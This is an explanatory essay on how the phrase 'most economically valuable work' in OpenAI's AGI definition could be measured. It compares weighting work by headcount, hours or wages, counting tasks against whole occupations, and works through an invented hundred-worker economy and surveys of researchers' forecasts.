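# How to count "most economically valuable work" in definitions of AGI

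## What the phrase "most economically valuable work" leaves open

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly the whole range of things people do with their minds, rather than a single task such as reading X-rays. Researchers and companies disagree about which systems would qualify. Perhaps the best-known definition comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that such systems benefit all of humanity.

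OpenAI's Charter doesn't specify the denominator for "most economically valuable work", meaning the total body of work against which to measure AI's part. It contains no list of jobs and doesn't refer to any official statistic. "Most" presumably means more than half. Without "the" in front of it, the word has to mean the greater part of valuable work, not the work with the highest value. Government statistics on work make this definition look easier to test than definitions based on intelligence or understanding, but two economists who agreed entirely about what AI can do could still disagree about whether it does "most" of the work without either making a mistake.

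"Economically valuable" can be read as a filter or as a scale. As a filter, it admits any work that has some economic value and counts every hour equally, so an hour of cleaning counts as much as an hour of surgery. As a scale, it also weights each hour by its value, so a surgeon's hour might count for ten of a cleaner's. Nothing in the Charter favours either reading, yet an AI system that is good at well-paid desk work and bad at cleaning will score much higher on the scale than on the filter. Even after choosing a reading, somebody has to choose which kind of value to count. The value of an hour's work could be the worker's wage, the price of the product, which the employer hopes will exceed the wage, or the benefit to the buyer, which may exceed the price.

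Counting work also requires a unit, which could be whole jobs or the separate activities within them. A system that could do half the activities in every job might still be unable to do any job in full.

It is also unclear whose work to count. OpenAI is an American company, but its mission concerns all of humanity, and farm workers make up a far larger share of the workforce worldwide than in the United States. The date is unclear too, because the mix of jobs has changed since the Charter was published in 2018, and AI will keep changing it. Finally, some activities may not be "work" in the relevant sense. Laying bricks surely is, but cooking dinner for one's own children is less clear, because it takes effort and a hired cook would be paid to do it, but a parent is not.

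Other definitions of AGI fill some of these gaps but not others. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, which covers systems usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. METR's own working definition is AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months. This excludes physical work and sets a higher threshold than "most", but it doesn't specify how to weight different kinds of work. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) sets OpenAI's wording beside that of its rivals, including Google, which defines AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks". Google's definition makes the task the unit of counting, but it also doesn't specify how much one task counts against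 another.

The fullest specification in their collection comes from Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who prefers the term "transformative AI". Mann imagines an employer who takes on an agent for a job without knowing that it is an AI. If the employer ends up hiring it, the agent has passed what Mann calls the Economic Turing Test. Transformative AI arrives when AI can pass for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs. This definition specifies a unit (the job), a weight (money) and a threshold (50%), but not a country or a year. It also gives unpaid work no weight, though no one has argued that such work should be excluded.

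### Brockman's "AGI era"

The question became pressing on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that operates ordinary software through the screen, as an office worker does. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he said "I think it might be about this model", but left it to users to decide. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) quotes a firmer remark: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

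Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report by Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". An agreement with Microsoft had tied payments to AGI until the two companies rewrote the terms in April 2026 (Willison 2026).

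That left reporters to supply the definition themselves. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, put the claim beside the Charter's wording. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, gave the wording as "all economically valuable work", done as well as or better than humans do it. The change from "most" to "all" is larger than it looks, as the arithmetic below shows. The newsletter techtrenches.dev argued that readers could check the Charter's definition, unlike a mood, "because it pointed at payroll". The Charter doesn't mention payroll, though this is a natural way to read it and Mann's test rests on something like it. Profits are economically valuable too, and so, on many accounts, is much unpaid work.

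The impressive results OpenAI presented at the launch show how well AI does certain kinds of work, but they don't measure how much of the economy consists of such work. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task. TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials did not include GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work.

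Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society, while also saying that it is "sort of" here. The definition still matters because a promise in OpenAI's Charter depends on it. If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits itself to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and nobody can estimate that chance without knowing what counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) adds that whoever sets the working definition also determines when people can say that AGI has arrived, and that this timing can move company valuations and set off or delay regulation.

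### Coverage as a weighted average

All the gaps in the Charter's phrase have a place in one formula. Divide the work into pieces, estimate for each piece the share that AI can do, and give each piece a weight, which is how much it counts towards the total. Then:

**coverage = sum of (weight × share AI can do) ÷ sum of weights**

The weighted share of work that AI can do is C = Σwᵢaᵢ / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of piece i and aᵢ is the share of that piece AI can do. AI can do "most" of the work once C passes a threshold, which is 50% on the plainest reading of "most".

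The unit of work determines what i counts. The weight wᵢ depends on the kind of value and on the year, since wages and jobs change. The country and boundary determine which pieces of work are in the sum; leaving a piece out is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

Suppose a firm has two employees, a bookkeeper and a roofer, and AI can do 80% of the bookkeeper's job and 10% of the roofer's. If each person counts once, coverage is (0.8 + 0.1) ÷ 2, or 45%, so AI does less than half of the firm's work. If pay is the weight instead, and the bookkeeper earns twice as much as the roofer, coverage for the same AI and the same firm is (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1) ÷ 3, or about 57%.

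How far a change of weights can move the result depends on how closely the weights follow AI's strengths. Coverage always equals the plain average of the shares plus a correction:

C = average of a + (covariance of w and a) ÷ (average of w)

The covariance is positive when AI tends to be good at the heavily weighted pieces, negative when it tends to be bad at them, and zero when there is no such tendency. In the two-person firm, the correction is just under 12 percentage points, which accounts for the full difference between 45% and 57%. The choice of denominator matters because AI's abilities are uneven in ways that correlate with pay, whether the work is done at a desk, and which country the worker lives in.

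The formula also shows why Forlini's "all" matters. Whatever the weights are, coverage reaches 100% only when AI can do the whole of every piece that has any weight. A definition that says "all" therefore needs a boundary but no weights, whereas under "most" the verdict can depend on the weights.

### The pass rule

Every share in the formula depends on a judgement that AI "can do" something, which requires a standard, the pass rule. OpenAI also left much of this standard open. "Outperform humans" might mean outperforming the best human at a given task, a person picked at random, or the average of everyone alive. Fletcher and Khan find all three in use, along with comparisons against many people at once. Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels, which METR summarises, ranges from matching unskilled people at non-physical tasks to outperforming every skilled human.

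Cost is another part of the pass rule. Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which AI experts were asked about machines that can do every task "better and more cheaply" than human workers, whereas the Charter's definition doesn't mention price. A fair comparison would compare the wage for a finished piece of work with the full cost of getting the same piece from AI, including failed attempts. TechRepublic reports that Brockman made a similar point at the Astra launch, telling reporters that customers want to know "the price per task" rather than the price per token (the small chunk of text by which AI companies bill).

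A system that still needs a person to direct it may not be "highly autonomous". At the same briefing, the OpenAI researcher Mia Glaese looked forward to people delegating more complex work while "directing the work at a much higher level" (quoted by Franzen). Finally, a system may be able to do a job without being hired for it. Mann's test requires that an employer hire the agent, while the Charter's "outperform" seems to require only ability.

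An assumption belongs to the pass rule if changing it could alter the verdict on a single piece of work, and to the denominator if changing it alters only how much that verdict counts. Aguilera Briones observes that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. Only the choice of tasks concerns the denominator. The unit of work is the only assumption that is hard to classify, because a system that passes each task in a job separately may still not pass on the job as a whole.

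Definitions based on economic outcomes need no denominator, because they don't measure what share of work AI does. METR lists two: world economic growth of 10% a year, and the $100 billion profit threshold reportedly in the old Microsoft agreement.

Aguilera Briones also ran a trial that shows how an economic definition can fail to give a verdict. It used sources from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on performance supported the claim, while those based on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. The economic definitions gave an indeterminate result because there was too little evidence that AI was substituting for labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so the trial illustrates the problem but does not measure it. AI has changed a lot since 2025, and better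 evidence on substitution would now fill in many of the shares, but it would not supply the weights.

The invented economy below uses a single rule for what AI can do, so that differences in the shares come only from the choice of denominator. AI can do a piece of work if, without supervision, it does that work better than the median person now doing it and at no higher cost, even if no employer has adopted it. A stricter rule would lower the shares.

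### Where real weights come from

For the United States, four official sources supply most of the material.

- **O*NET** is a database, sponsored by the US Department of Labor, that describes about 900 occupations through roughly 19,000 separate tasks. It has ratings of how important and how frequent the tasks are, but no prices.
- **Occupational codes** sort every job into a fixed list of categories, so that figures from different surveys refer to the same thing. The American list is the Standard Occupational Classification, and the International Labour Organization maintains a counterpart for comparing countries.
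- **The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS)**, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, is a survey of employers that yields the number of employees and their wages in each occupation. It omits the self-employed and does not record the hours people actually work, which have to come from elsewhere.
- **National accounts** are the system of records behind GDP. They show what each industry produces and how the income divides between workers and owners, but they follow industries instead of occupations and leave out most unpaid work in the home.

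None of these sources is enough on its own to compute coverage. O*NET lists tasks but not their monetary value, the OEWS reports wages but doesn't break them down by task, and the national accounts include a hospital's total output but don't separate out its nurses' contribution. Calculating a figure for the whole economy therefore requires joining the sources, and each join requires deciding how to distribute a number from one source across the categories of another.

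### An economy of a hundred workers

An invented economy avoids those joins and makes the arithmetic easy to check. It has a hundred paid workers in five occupations, all in one country during one ordinary week.

| Occupation | Workers | Weekly hours each | Hourly wage | Total weekly hours | Weekly wage bill | AI coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, finance and law | 20 | 40 | $70 | 800 | $56,000 | 90% |
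| Office support | 20 | 40 | $25 | 800 | $20,000 | 80% |
| Nursing | 15 | 36 | $45 | 540 | $24,300 | 30% |
| Building and repair | 20 | 42 | $30 | 840 | $25,200 | 5% |
| Shops, kitchens and cleaning | 25 | 28 | $16 | 700 | $11,200 | 20% |
| **Total** | **100** | | | **3,680** | **$136,700** | |

Total hours are workers times weekly hours, and the wage bill is total hours times the hourly wage. The last column is the share of each occupation's work that AI can do under the pass rule above. These shares are made up, not estimated for any real model, but they follow the familiar pattern of being higher for desk jobs than for construction.

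The relative sizes of the occupation groups depend on how they are measured. Shops, kitchens and cleaning is the largest group by headcount but has the smallest wage bill, because its workers have short weeks and low pay. Software, finance and law employs a fifth of the workers and accounts for about 41% of the pay. Coverage for the whole economy is a weighted average across the groups, so it must lie between 5% and 90% whatever the weights, and a threshold of 50% falls well inside that range.

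## Choosing the unit: tasks or occupations

The table of a hundred workers mixes two units, occupations and tasks. Each row is an occupation, but the last column gives the share of that occupation's work that AI can do, and the natural way to estimate that share is task by task. To describe the whole economy, one can report either the share of tasks that AI can do or the share of occupations that it could take over.

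O*NET lists both occupations and the tasks within them. *From Occupations to Tasks* (2025) uses a language model to predict how automation will affect each task. The model predicted that machines would substitute for people in 34% of the tasks, but only about 25% of the occupations were rated at substantial risk of automation.

There is a good case for either unit. Technology rarely replaces "a job title in a single stroke", as the economist Joshua Gans writes in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, and usually takes over particular activities within a job. The Charter also speaks of "work", which fits activities better than jobs. On the other hand, employers fill whole jobs, and labour markets price jobs, not tasks, as Garicano, Li and Wu point out in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (2026). Mann's Economic Turing Test also uses jobs as its unit.

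### From a task list to a verdict on a job

Anyone counting occupations has to decide how much of a job AI must be able to do before the job counts. If aᵢ is the share of occupation i's work that AI can do, and m is the pass mark, then:

**share of occupations covered = number of occupations with aᵢ ≥ m ÷ number of occupations**

AI must be able to do every task in the job if m is 100%, but only half of them if m is 50%. A compromise is to count only the most important tasks, such as the five that O*NET rates highest, and require AI to be able to do all of them.

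A receptionist might have ten tasks that take equal amounts of time. AI can do eight of them, including booking appointments and answering routine emails, but it can't sign for parcels or help a visitor who has fallen ill. The job fails if AI must be able to do every task, but passes if AI only has to do a majority. Under the top-five rule, the job passes only if signing for parcels and helping sick visitors both rank sixth or lower.

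The share of a job's tasks that AI must affect before the job counts can change a headline figure several times over. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, cites a 2023 estimate by Eloundou and three co-authors that around 80% of US workers had jobs in which language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks, but only about 19% had jobs in which they could affect half or more. Both percentages come from the same task ratings, so the gap comes from the threshold. "Affect" is also a weak standard, since a task counts if a language model would halve the time a person needs for it.

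Applying a 50% threshold twice, first to the work within each job and then to the share of jobs that pass, can also give a different answer from applying it once to all work. In the same way, a party can win most districts but lose the popular vote. Suppose all jobs are the same size. If AI can do half the work in 51% of jobs and none in the rest, most jobs pass, though AI can do only about a quarter of all work. If AI can do all the work in 49% of jobs and 49% of the work in the rest, most jobs fail, though AI can do about 74% of all work.

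Accounting for the different tasks within occupations can also lower an estimate of how many jobs are at risk. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reports that when Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn did this for occupations that had looked exposed as a whole, their estimates of the share of jobs at high risk fell to 9–14% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They were still counting jobs, but many jobs in seemingly vulnerable occupations included work that machines could not easily do.

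### Forecasts for "every task" and "all occupations"

AI researchers' forecasts of full automation differ by decades depending on whether they are asked about tasks or occupations. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked 1,714 of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked 774 about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

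The survey's organisers randomly assigned people to the two questions, as Grace explains in an *FAQ* on the method, so differences between the groups probably don't explain the gap. The gap also appeared in earlier surveys. In 2016 the dates were 2061 for tasks and 2136 for occupations, and in 2022 they were 2060 and 2164. The gap is much narrower at the early end of the forecasts. In 2023, researchers put a 10% chance on tasks by 2027 and on occupations by 2037.

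The gap is puzzling because both questions use the word "all", so the answers for tasks and occupations should agree. If machines can do every task, they can do every task in any occupation. Grace and colleagues similarly note that an occupation is either a complicated task or a collection of tasks, and write that they do not know what explains the gap.

The researchers offer some possible explanations for the gap. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the wording changed people's answers. Respondents may also see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the researchers do. The questions differed in other ways too. Only the one about tasks told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The people asked about occupations had first forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail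 salespeople and AI researchers, and had then tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such an occupation may well have led them to predict a later date for full automation.

Framing affected the answers elsewhere in the survey. Some respondents named the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, while others gave its probability by a given year. On the question about tasks, this change alone moved the 50% date from 17 years away to 34. That shift is large, but only a quarter of the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations.

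*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have read it that way, although both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Alternatively, the later date may partly reflect a belief that a job includes something its task list omits, such as noticing what needs doing or taking responsibility when things go wrong. The survey can't separate the effect of this belief from the effects of question wording and order.

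Both dates reflect what researchers thought in 2023. Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024 and described its results as "coming soon", but the forecasting review just mentioned, written in early 2026, still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* has forecasts from April and May 2026, but from a different panel answering different questions.

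### Remote tasks and remote jobs

Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, compared the two units without asking anyone for a forecast. Barnett had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every task in O*NET according to whether a person could do it entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection, and then checked a small random sample by hand. About 34% of tasks qualified. But only about 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled as remote, and only 18% had all of their top three. (Dingel and Neiman, who classified whole occupations during the pandemic, had found that people could do 37% of US jobs from home.)

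The gap between the 34% task figure and the 13% occupation figure depends on how remote tasks are spread across jobs. If each task had an independent 34% chance of being remote, the chance that all of an occupation's top five were remote would be 0.34⁵, or about 0.5%. If every job were either wholly remote or wholly in person, and all jobs had equally long task lists, the occupation figure would be 34%. The actual figure is between these two because remote tasks cluster in certain jobs, but many are in jobs that also include in-person work.

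Barnett used remote work as a stand-in for what AI could do without robots, not for what it can do now. An AI that could do every remote task and nothing else would cover about a third of tasks but, under the top-five rule, only about an eighth of occupations. Both figures are below 50%, so the choice of unit would affect how far this AI seemed from the threshold but not whether it met it.

### How a few tasks can hold a job together

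A strict pass mark makes sense if the tasks in a job depend on each other. Economists often model this with an "O-ring" production function, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Michael Kremer introduced the model in 1993. It multiplies the qualities of the steps in making a product, so one very bad step can ruin the whole. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this model to the tasks within a single job.

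Imas sets out the model in a simple form. A job has n tasks, and its output is the product of their qualities. The worker has h hours to divide among the tasks, and the quality of each is a × the hours spent on it, where a is the worker's productivity. With the time spread evenly, output is (ah/n)ⁿ. Now let a machine take over k of the tasks at a fixed quality θ, so that the worker can spend all h hours on the rest:

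**output = θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ**

If a machine's quality on one task is zero, giving it that task makes output zero, however well it does the others. An AI that can do nine out of ten tasks has 90% coverage by a plain count, but the firm still needs a person for the tenth. Even an AI that gets each of twenty tasks right 95% of the time will get all twenty right only about 36% of the time, if its errors are independent.

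In the same model, automation can make the remaining worker more valuable. If a worker splits the day equally between two tasks and does each at quality 1, the job's output is 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine then takes over one task at quality 1, the worker spends the whole day on the other and doubles its quality, so output rises to 2. Output would rise even if the machine did its task worse than the worker had, provided its quality was above 0.5. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. They conclude that when tasks are complements, the usual exposure indices, which average over tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

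That conclusion is about displacement. In the two-task job, the worker keeps the position and perhaps gets a raise, even though a machine now does half of what they used to do. So the O-ring argument is a good reason to count occupations if "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" means being able to replace most workers, but a much weaker one if the phrase refers to the amount of work AI can do.

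The number of tasks in a job also matters. Imas points out that if a machine takes over one task in a job with twenty, a person must still do the other nineteen, whereas a job with only one task disappears. Firms therefore have more reason to pay for automation when it would remove the last human task. For this reason, Imas worries about truck drivers, even though management consultants score higher on most measures of exposure to AI.

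### When firms redraw jobs

Using a fixed list of occupations means assuming that each job will keep its present mix of tasks. Employers can change that mix, which is the main reply to the O-ring argument. Gans, who co-wrote the argument, also makes this reply. For example, a hospital might have a radiologist who reads scans and advises other doctors, and a separate technical specialist who handles quality control. If AI starts reading the scans, the hospital might combine advising and quality control in one broad role, or keep a senior clinician for advising and a specialist for quality control. Neither outcome appears in a study that holds the old job description fixed.

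Redrawing jobs can change how many of them pass, even if AI has not improved. In the invented economy, office support employs 20 people, and AI can do 80% of the work. If each person spends a fifth of the week on things AI can't do, none of the 20 jobs passes at a mark of 100%. But if employers gather that work into four full-time jobs, the other 16 consist entirely of work that AI can do, and 80% of the jobs pass. If employers could redraw every job this freely, the share of jobs passing at the 100% mark would rise until it equalled the share of the work that AI can do.

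Some jobs are hard to take apart. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models a trade-off. Giving an expert simple tasks wastes expensive time, but giving them to someone else means that person has to reconstruct what the expert already knew. Automation tends to split a job if the machine has standard interfaces that anyone can use, and can widen it if operating the machine requires the worker's knowledge of the case. Garicano and colleagues similarly distinguish between weak bundles, where AI takes some tasks and the job narrows, and strong bundles, where AI improves the work but the person stays. Notes from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance on a talk by Garicano give radiology as an example of a strong bundle. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace radiologists, but radiology is now among the best-paid specialties and is hiring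 at record levels.

Firms can redraw tasks as well as jobs. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats work as a sequence of small steps that the firm groups into tasks. In its example, a data scientist defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. Suppose AI does the middle three steps and the data scientist checks only the draft. AI then does three of the five steps (60%), but only two (40%) without a human check. The data scientist now has three tasks: defining the question, checking the draft and presenting it. Since one check covers the whole chain of AI steps, the firm may even give AI a step that, taken alone, a person would do better.

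Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in data on which O*NET tasks people already use AI for. AI did neighbouring steps together more often than chance would predict. Among workflows with the same share of steps suited to AI, AI did less of the work when those steps were scattered. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they had a language model generate the order, but they found the same pattern in business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

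In their model, job boundaries stay fixed in the short run and firms redraw them in the long run. This suggests that, roughly, a count of occupations with a high pass mark is closer to what AI could take over with jobs as they are, while a count of tasks is closer to what it could take over once employers had reorganised those jobs. The Charter doesn't say how long employers would have to reorganise, but its use of the word "work" slightly favours counting tasks.

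### Splitting one occupation into three

A plain count of occupations has a further defect, because the result depends on how finely the official list divides them. In the invented economy, AI coverage in the five occupations is 90%, 80%, 30%, 5% and 20%, and the plain average is 45%. The list could split software, finance and law into three occupations. If each has the same 90% coverage, the average across the seven occupations is (3 × 90 + 80 + 30 + 5 + 20) ÷ 7, or 57.9%. The average is now above 50%, although neither the work nor AI's abilities have changed. Splitting building and repair into roofers, plumbers and electricians instead, each with 5% coverage, lowers the average to 33.6%.

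| | Original five occupations | Software, finance and law split into three | Building and repair split into three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 45% | 57.9% | 33.6% |
| Occupations passing at 90% | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Occupations passing at 50% | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |

Task lists have the same weakness, because the count depends on how finely the analyst divides the work. An analyst could list "answer correspondence" as one task, or list letters, emails and phone messages separately and count three.

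Weighting each occupation by its size keeps the average the same when one occupation is split into three, because the three new entries together cover the same 20 workers. Splitting can still change how many jobs reach a pass mark, because a combined occupation can hide differences within it. Suppose software, finance and law are equally large and AI coverage in them is 100%, 95% and 75%. Their combined average is 90%, so all 20 workers' jobs pass at a 90% mark if they are listed as one occupation. Law fails if the three are listed separately, and a third of those jobs no longer count.

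## Choosing the weight: workers, hours or wages

Weighting each occupation by its size keeps the average the same when an official list splits one occupation into three. But size could be measured by number of workers, hours worked or total pay. In the invented economy of a hundred workers, this choice determines whether AI counts as able to do most of the work.

### The invented economy under each weight

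With the number of workers as the weight, the coverage formula gives:

(20 × 0.90 + 20 × 0.80 + 15 × 0.30 + 20 × 0.05 + 25 × 0.20) ÷ 100 = 44.5 ÷ 100 = **44.5%**

Using weekly hours instead gives:

(800 × 0.90 + 800 × 0.80 + 540 × 0.30 + 840 × 0.05 + 700 × 0.20) ÷ 3,680 = 1,704 ÷ 3,680 = **46.3%**

And using the weekly wage bill, in dollars, gives:

(56,000 × 0.90 + 20,000 × 0.80 + 24,300 × 0.30 + 25,200 × 0.05 + 11,200 × 0.20) ÷ 136,700 = 77,190 ÷ 136,700 = **56.5%**

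Coverage is above half only when weighted by the wage bill. The table below shows how many percentage points each occupation contributes to each result. The last column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Occupation | Weighted by workers | Weighted by hours | Weighted by wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, finance and law | 18.0 | 19.6 | 36.9 |
| Office support | 16.0 | 17.4 | 11.7 |
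| Nursing | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Building and repair | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Shops, kitchens and cleaning | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| **Coverage** | **44.5%** | **46.3%** | **56.5%** |

The gap comes from software, finance and law, which has 20% of the workers and 22% of the hours but 41% of the pay. It contributes 17 points more to coverage under wages than under hours. Office support has the opposite effect. AI can do 80% of that work, but it pays $25 an hour, below the economy's average of about $37, so it counts for less under wages. Wage weighting raises coverage only because AI is good at *well-paid* desk work. If software, finance and law paid about $42 an hour instead of $70, wage-weighted coverage would be exactly 50%.

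Weighting by hours instead of workers changes little, because working weeks vary much less than pay. In the invented economy, the longest week is one and a half times the shortest, while the highest hourly wage is more than four times the lowest. Working weeks in the United States are also fairly similar. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, people in management, business and finance worked an average of 41.2 hours a week in 2025, compared with 38.3 for everyone at work. They made up 19.1% of the people at work and, based on those averages, worked 20.5% of the hours.

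### What each weight is good for

Weighting by headcount measures how many people AI might affect. A government planning for unemployment or retraining needs to know how many people do work that AI can do, whether they are cashiers or lawyers. One drawback is that someone who works eight hours a week counts as much as someone who works fifty.

Weighting by hours fixes that problem and fits the everyday meaning of "work" as something people spend time on. Hours also track human effort, so they are the natural weight if the question is how much human toil AI could take over. But they give an hour of surgery no extra weight for the years of training it requires.

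Weighting by wages counts work by what employers pay for it, which puts different jobs, such as plumbing and tax advice, on one scale. It also gives a rough idea of how much money is at stake for a firm that might buy AI instead. But it counts some people much more than others. An American chief executive earns, on average, about eight times as much per hour as a cashier, so an AI system could pass a wage-weighted threshold while still being unable to do most people's jobs.

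Weighting by hours makes sense if "economically valuable" only determines which work counts. If it also determines how much that work counts, wages make more sense, but anyone who chooses them has to defend the idea that pay measures value.

### Whether pay measures the value of work

The usual defence of weighting by wages comes from the theory of competitive markets. Suppose a firm pays bookkeepers $25 an hour. Each extra hour of bookkeeping adds a little less to revenue than the one before, and the firm keeps hiring until the last hour adds only about $25. If bookkeepers added $40 an hour but earned $25, a rival could offer them $30 and still profit, which would push their pay up. Economists call what the last hour adds its marginal product, and conclude that in a competitive market the wage roughly equals the value of that product.

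Official statisticians rely on this argument. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics measures changes in the make-up of the workforce, it gives more weight to the hours of better-paid workers, treating their higher wages as an estimate of their marginal product. In a separate methods note, the Bureau says its productivity formula assumes that markets are perfectly competitive and so pay each input the value of what it adds at the margin.

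Real labour markets aren't perfectly competitive, and there are several reasons why pay might not match what work adds:

- **Bargaining power.** An employer with few local rivals can pay less than a worker adds, because the worker has nowhere better to go. A strong union can push pay in the other direction.
- **Licensing.** If the law lets only licensed people do a job, fewer people can compete for it and their pay rises. Part of a lawyer's fee may reflect this scarcity.
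- **Discrimination.** If employers pay women less than men for the same work, wage weights treat the women's work as less valuable. The problem affects the official method too, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics groups workers by age, education and gender and then weights their hours by median wages. An unfair pay gap between the groups would appear in its figures as a difference in productivity.
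- **Underpaid care.** American childcare workers earn $16.84 an hour on average, about half the national mean of $33.54 and less than the $17.94 that people earn for looking after animals. Parents can afford only so much, and many of the people who benefit from a well-raised child, such as future employers and taxpayers, pay nothing towards the care.

The mismatch can be even larger between countries, because a driver earns far more for the same hour of work in a rich country than in a poor one.

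These objections show that a wage is an imperfect measure of what work adds, but not how far off wage-weighted coverage is, or in which direction. Coverage depends only on relative pay. If every employer paid 80% of marginal product, coverage wouldn't change, because the 80% would cancel from the top and bottom of the fraction. Mispricing changes coverage only if it differs between the work AI can do and the work it can't. In the invented economy, correcting for underpaid cleaners would lower coverage, because AI can do little of their work, but correcting for underpaid office clerks would raise it.

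The size of the distortion also matters. Underpaid nursing could account for the result by itself only if nurses' work were truly worth about $127 an hour, instead of the $45 they earn. Work in shops, kitchens and cleaning would have to be worth about $58 an hour instead of $16. Errors that large seem unlikely, but several smaller ones could add up. If the true hourly values were $55 for software, finance and law, $60 for nursing, and $25 for shops, kitchens and cleaning, coverage would fall from 56.5% to 50.4%. So someone who thinks that licensing inflates pay at the top and that care is badly underpaid has a reasonable case for doubting a result of 56%, but a much weaker one for doubting 75%.

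Another reply drops the assumption that wages equal marginal product and treats a wage simply as what an employer pays for an hour's work. On this view, a wage-weighted figure measures only the share of labour spending that goes on work AI can do. That is a coherent reading of "economically valuable", though it makes the phrase mean "well paid". It leaves out consumer surplus, which is the extra amount buyers would have been willing to pay, and any benefit to people who aren't buying.

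Weighting by hours instead of wages also involves an assumption about value, since it amounts to setting every wage equal, and few people believe that an hour of every kind of work is worth the same. Wages seem the better default for a definition that contains the words "economically valuable", but the case for them is weaker if the definition is meant to track how AI affects people's lives.

### Working from home: 37% of jobs, 46% of wages

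The choice of weight can change the result. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for 46% of all wages. The study concerns the pandemic, not AI, but the same arithmetic applies to counting the work AI can do. Each occupation gets a yes or no, and the answers are then weighted by number of jobs or by wages.

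Dingel and Neiman used two O*NET surveys about what people do at work to classify whether each occupation can be done from home. They picked out 15 answers that rule out working from home, including spending most of the day walking or running, working outdoors every day, and rating the handling and moving of objects as very important. Any one of these answers ruled out the whole occupation. Wearing protective or safety equipment most of the time excluded the most jobs, at 39%. They then combined the classifications with official 2018 figures for employment and wages.

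To get the wage figure, Dingel and Neiman assumed that people in every occupation work the same number of hours. On that assumption, their two percentages imply that jobs that people can do from home pay about 45% more, on average, than jobs that they can't.

The 37% is an upper bound, as Dingel and Neiman point out, because their rule ignores many things that would make working from home difficult but not impossible. It counts 98% of teachers as able to work from home, and counting teachers as unable to would lower the figure by about six points. It also counts childcare workers as able to, though Dingel and Neiman scored them at zero when they rated occupations by their own judgement. The share of people who actually work from home is lower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People who teleworked or worked at home for pay* puts it at about 22% of people at work in 2025, or 35.4 million,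 including those who did so for only a few hours a week.

The share of jobs, however, has changed little since 2018. Applying Dingel and Neiman's rate for each major occupational group to the newer mix of jobs in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026) gives 37% again.

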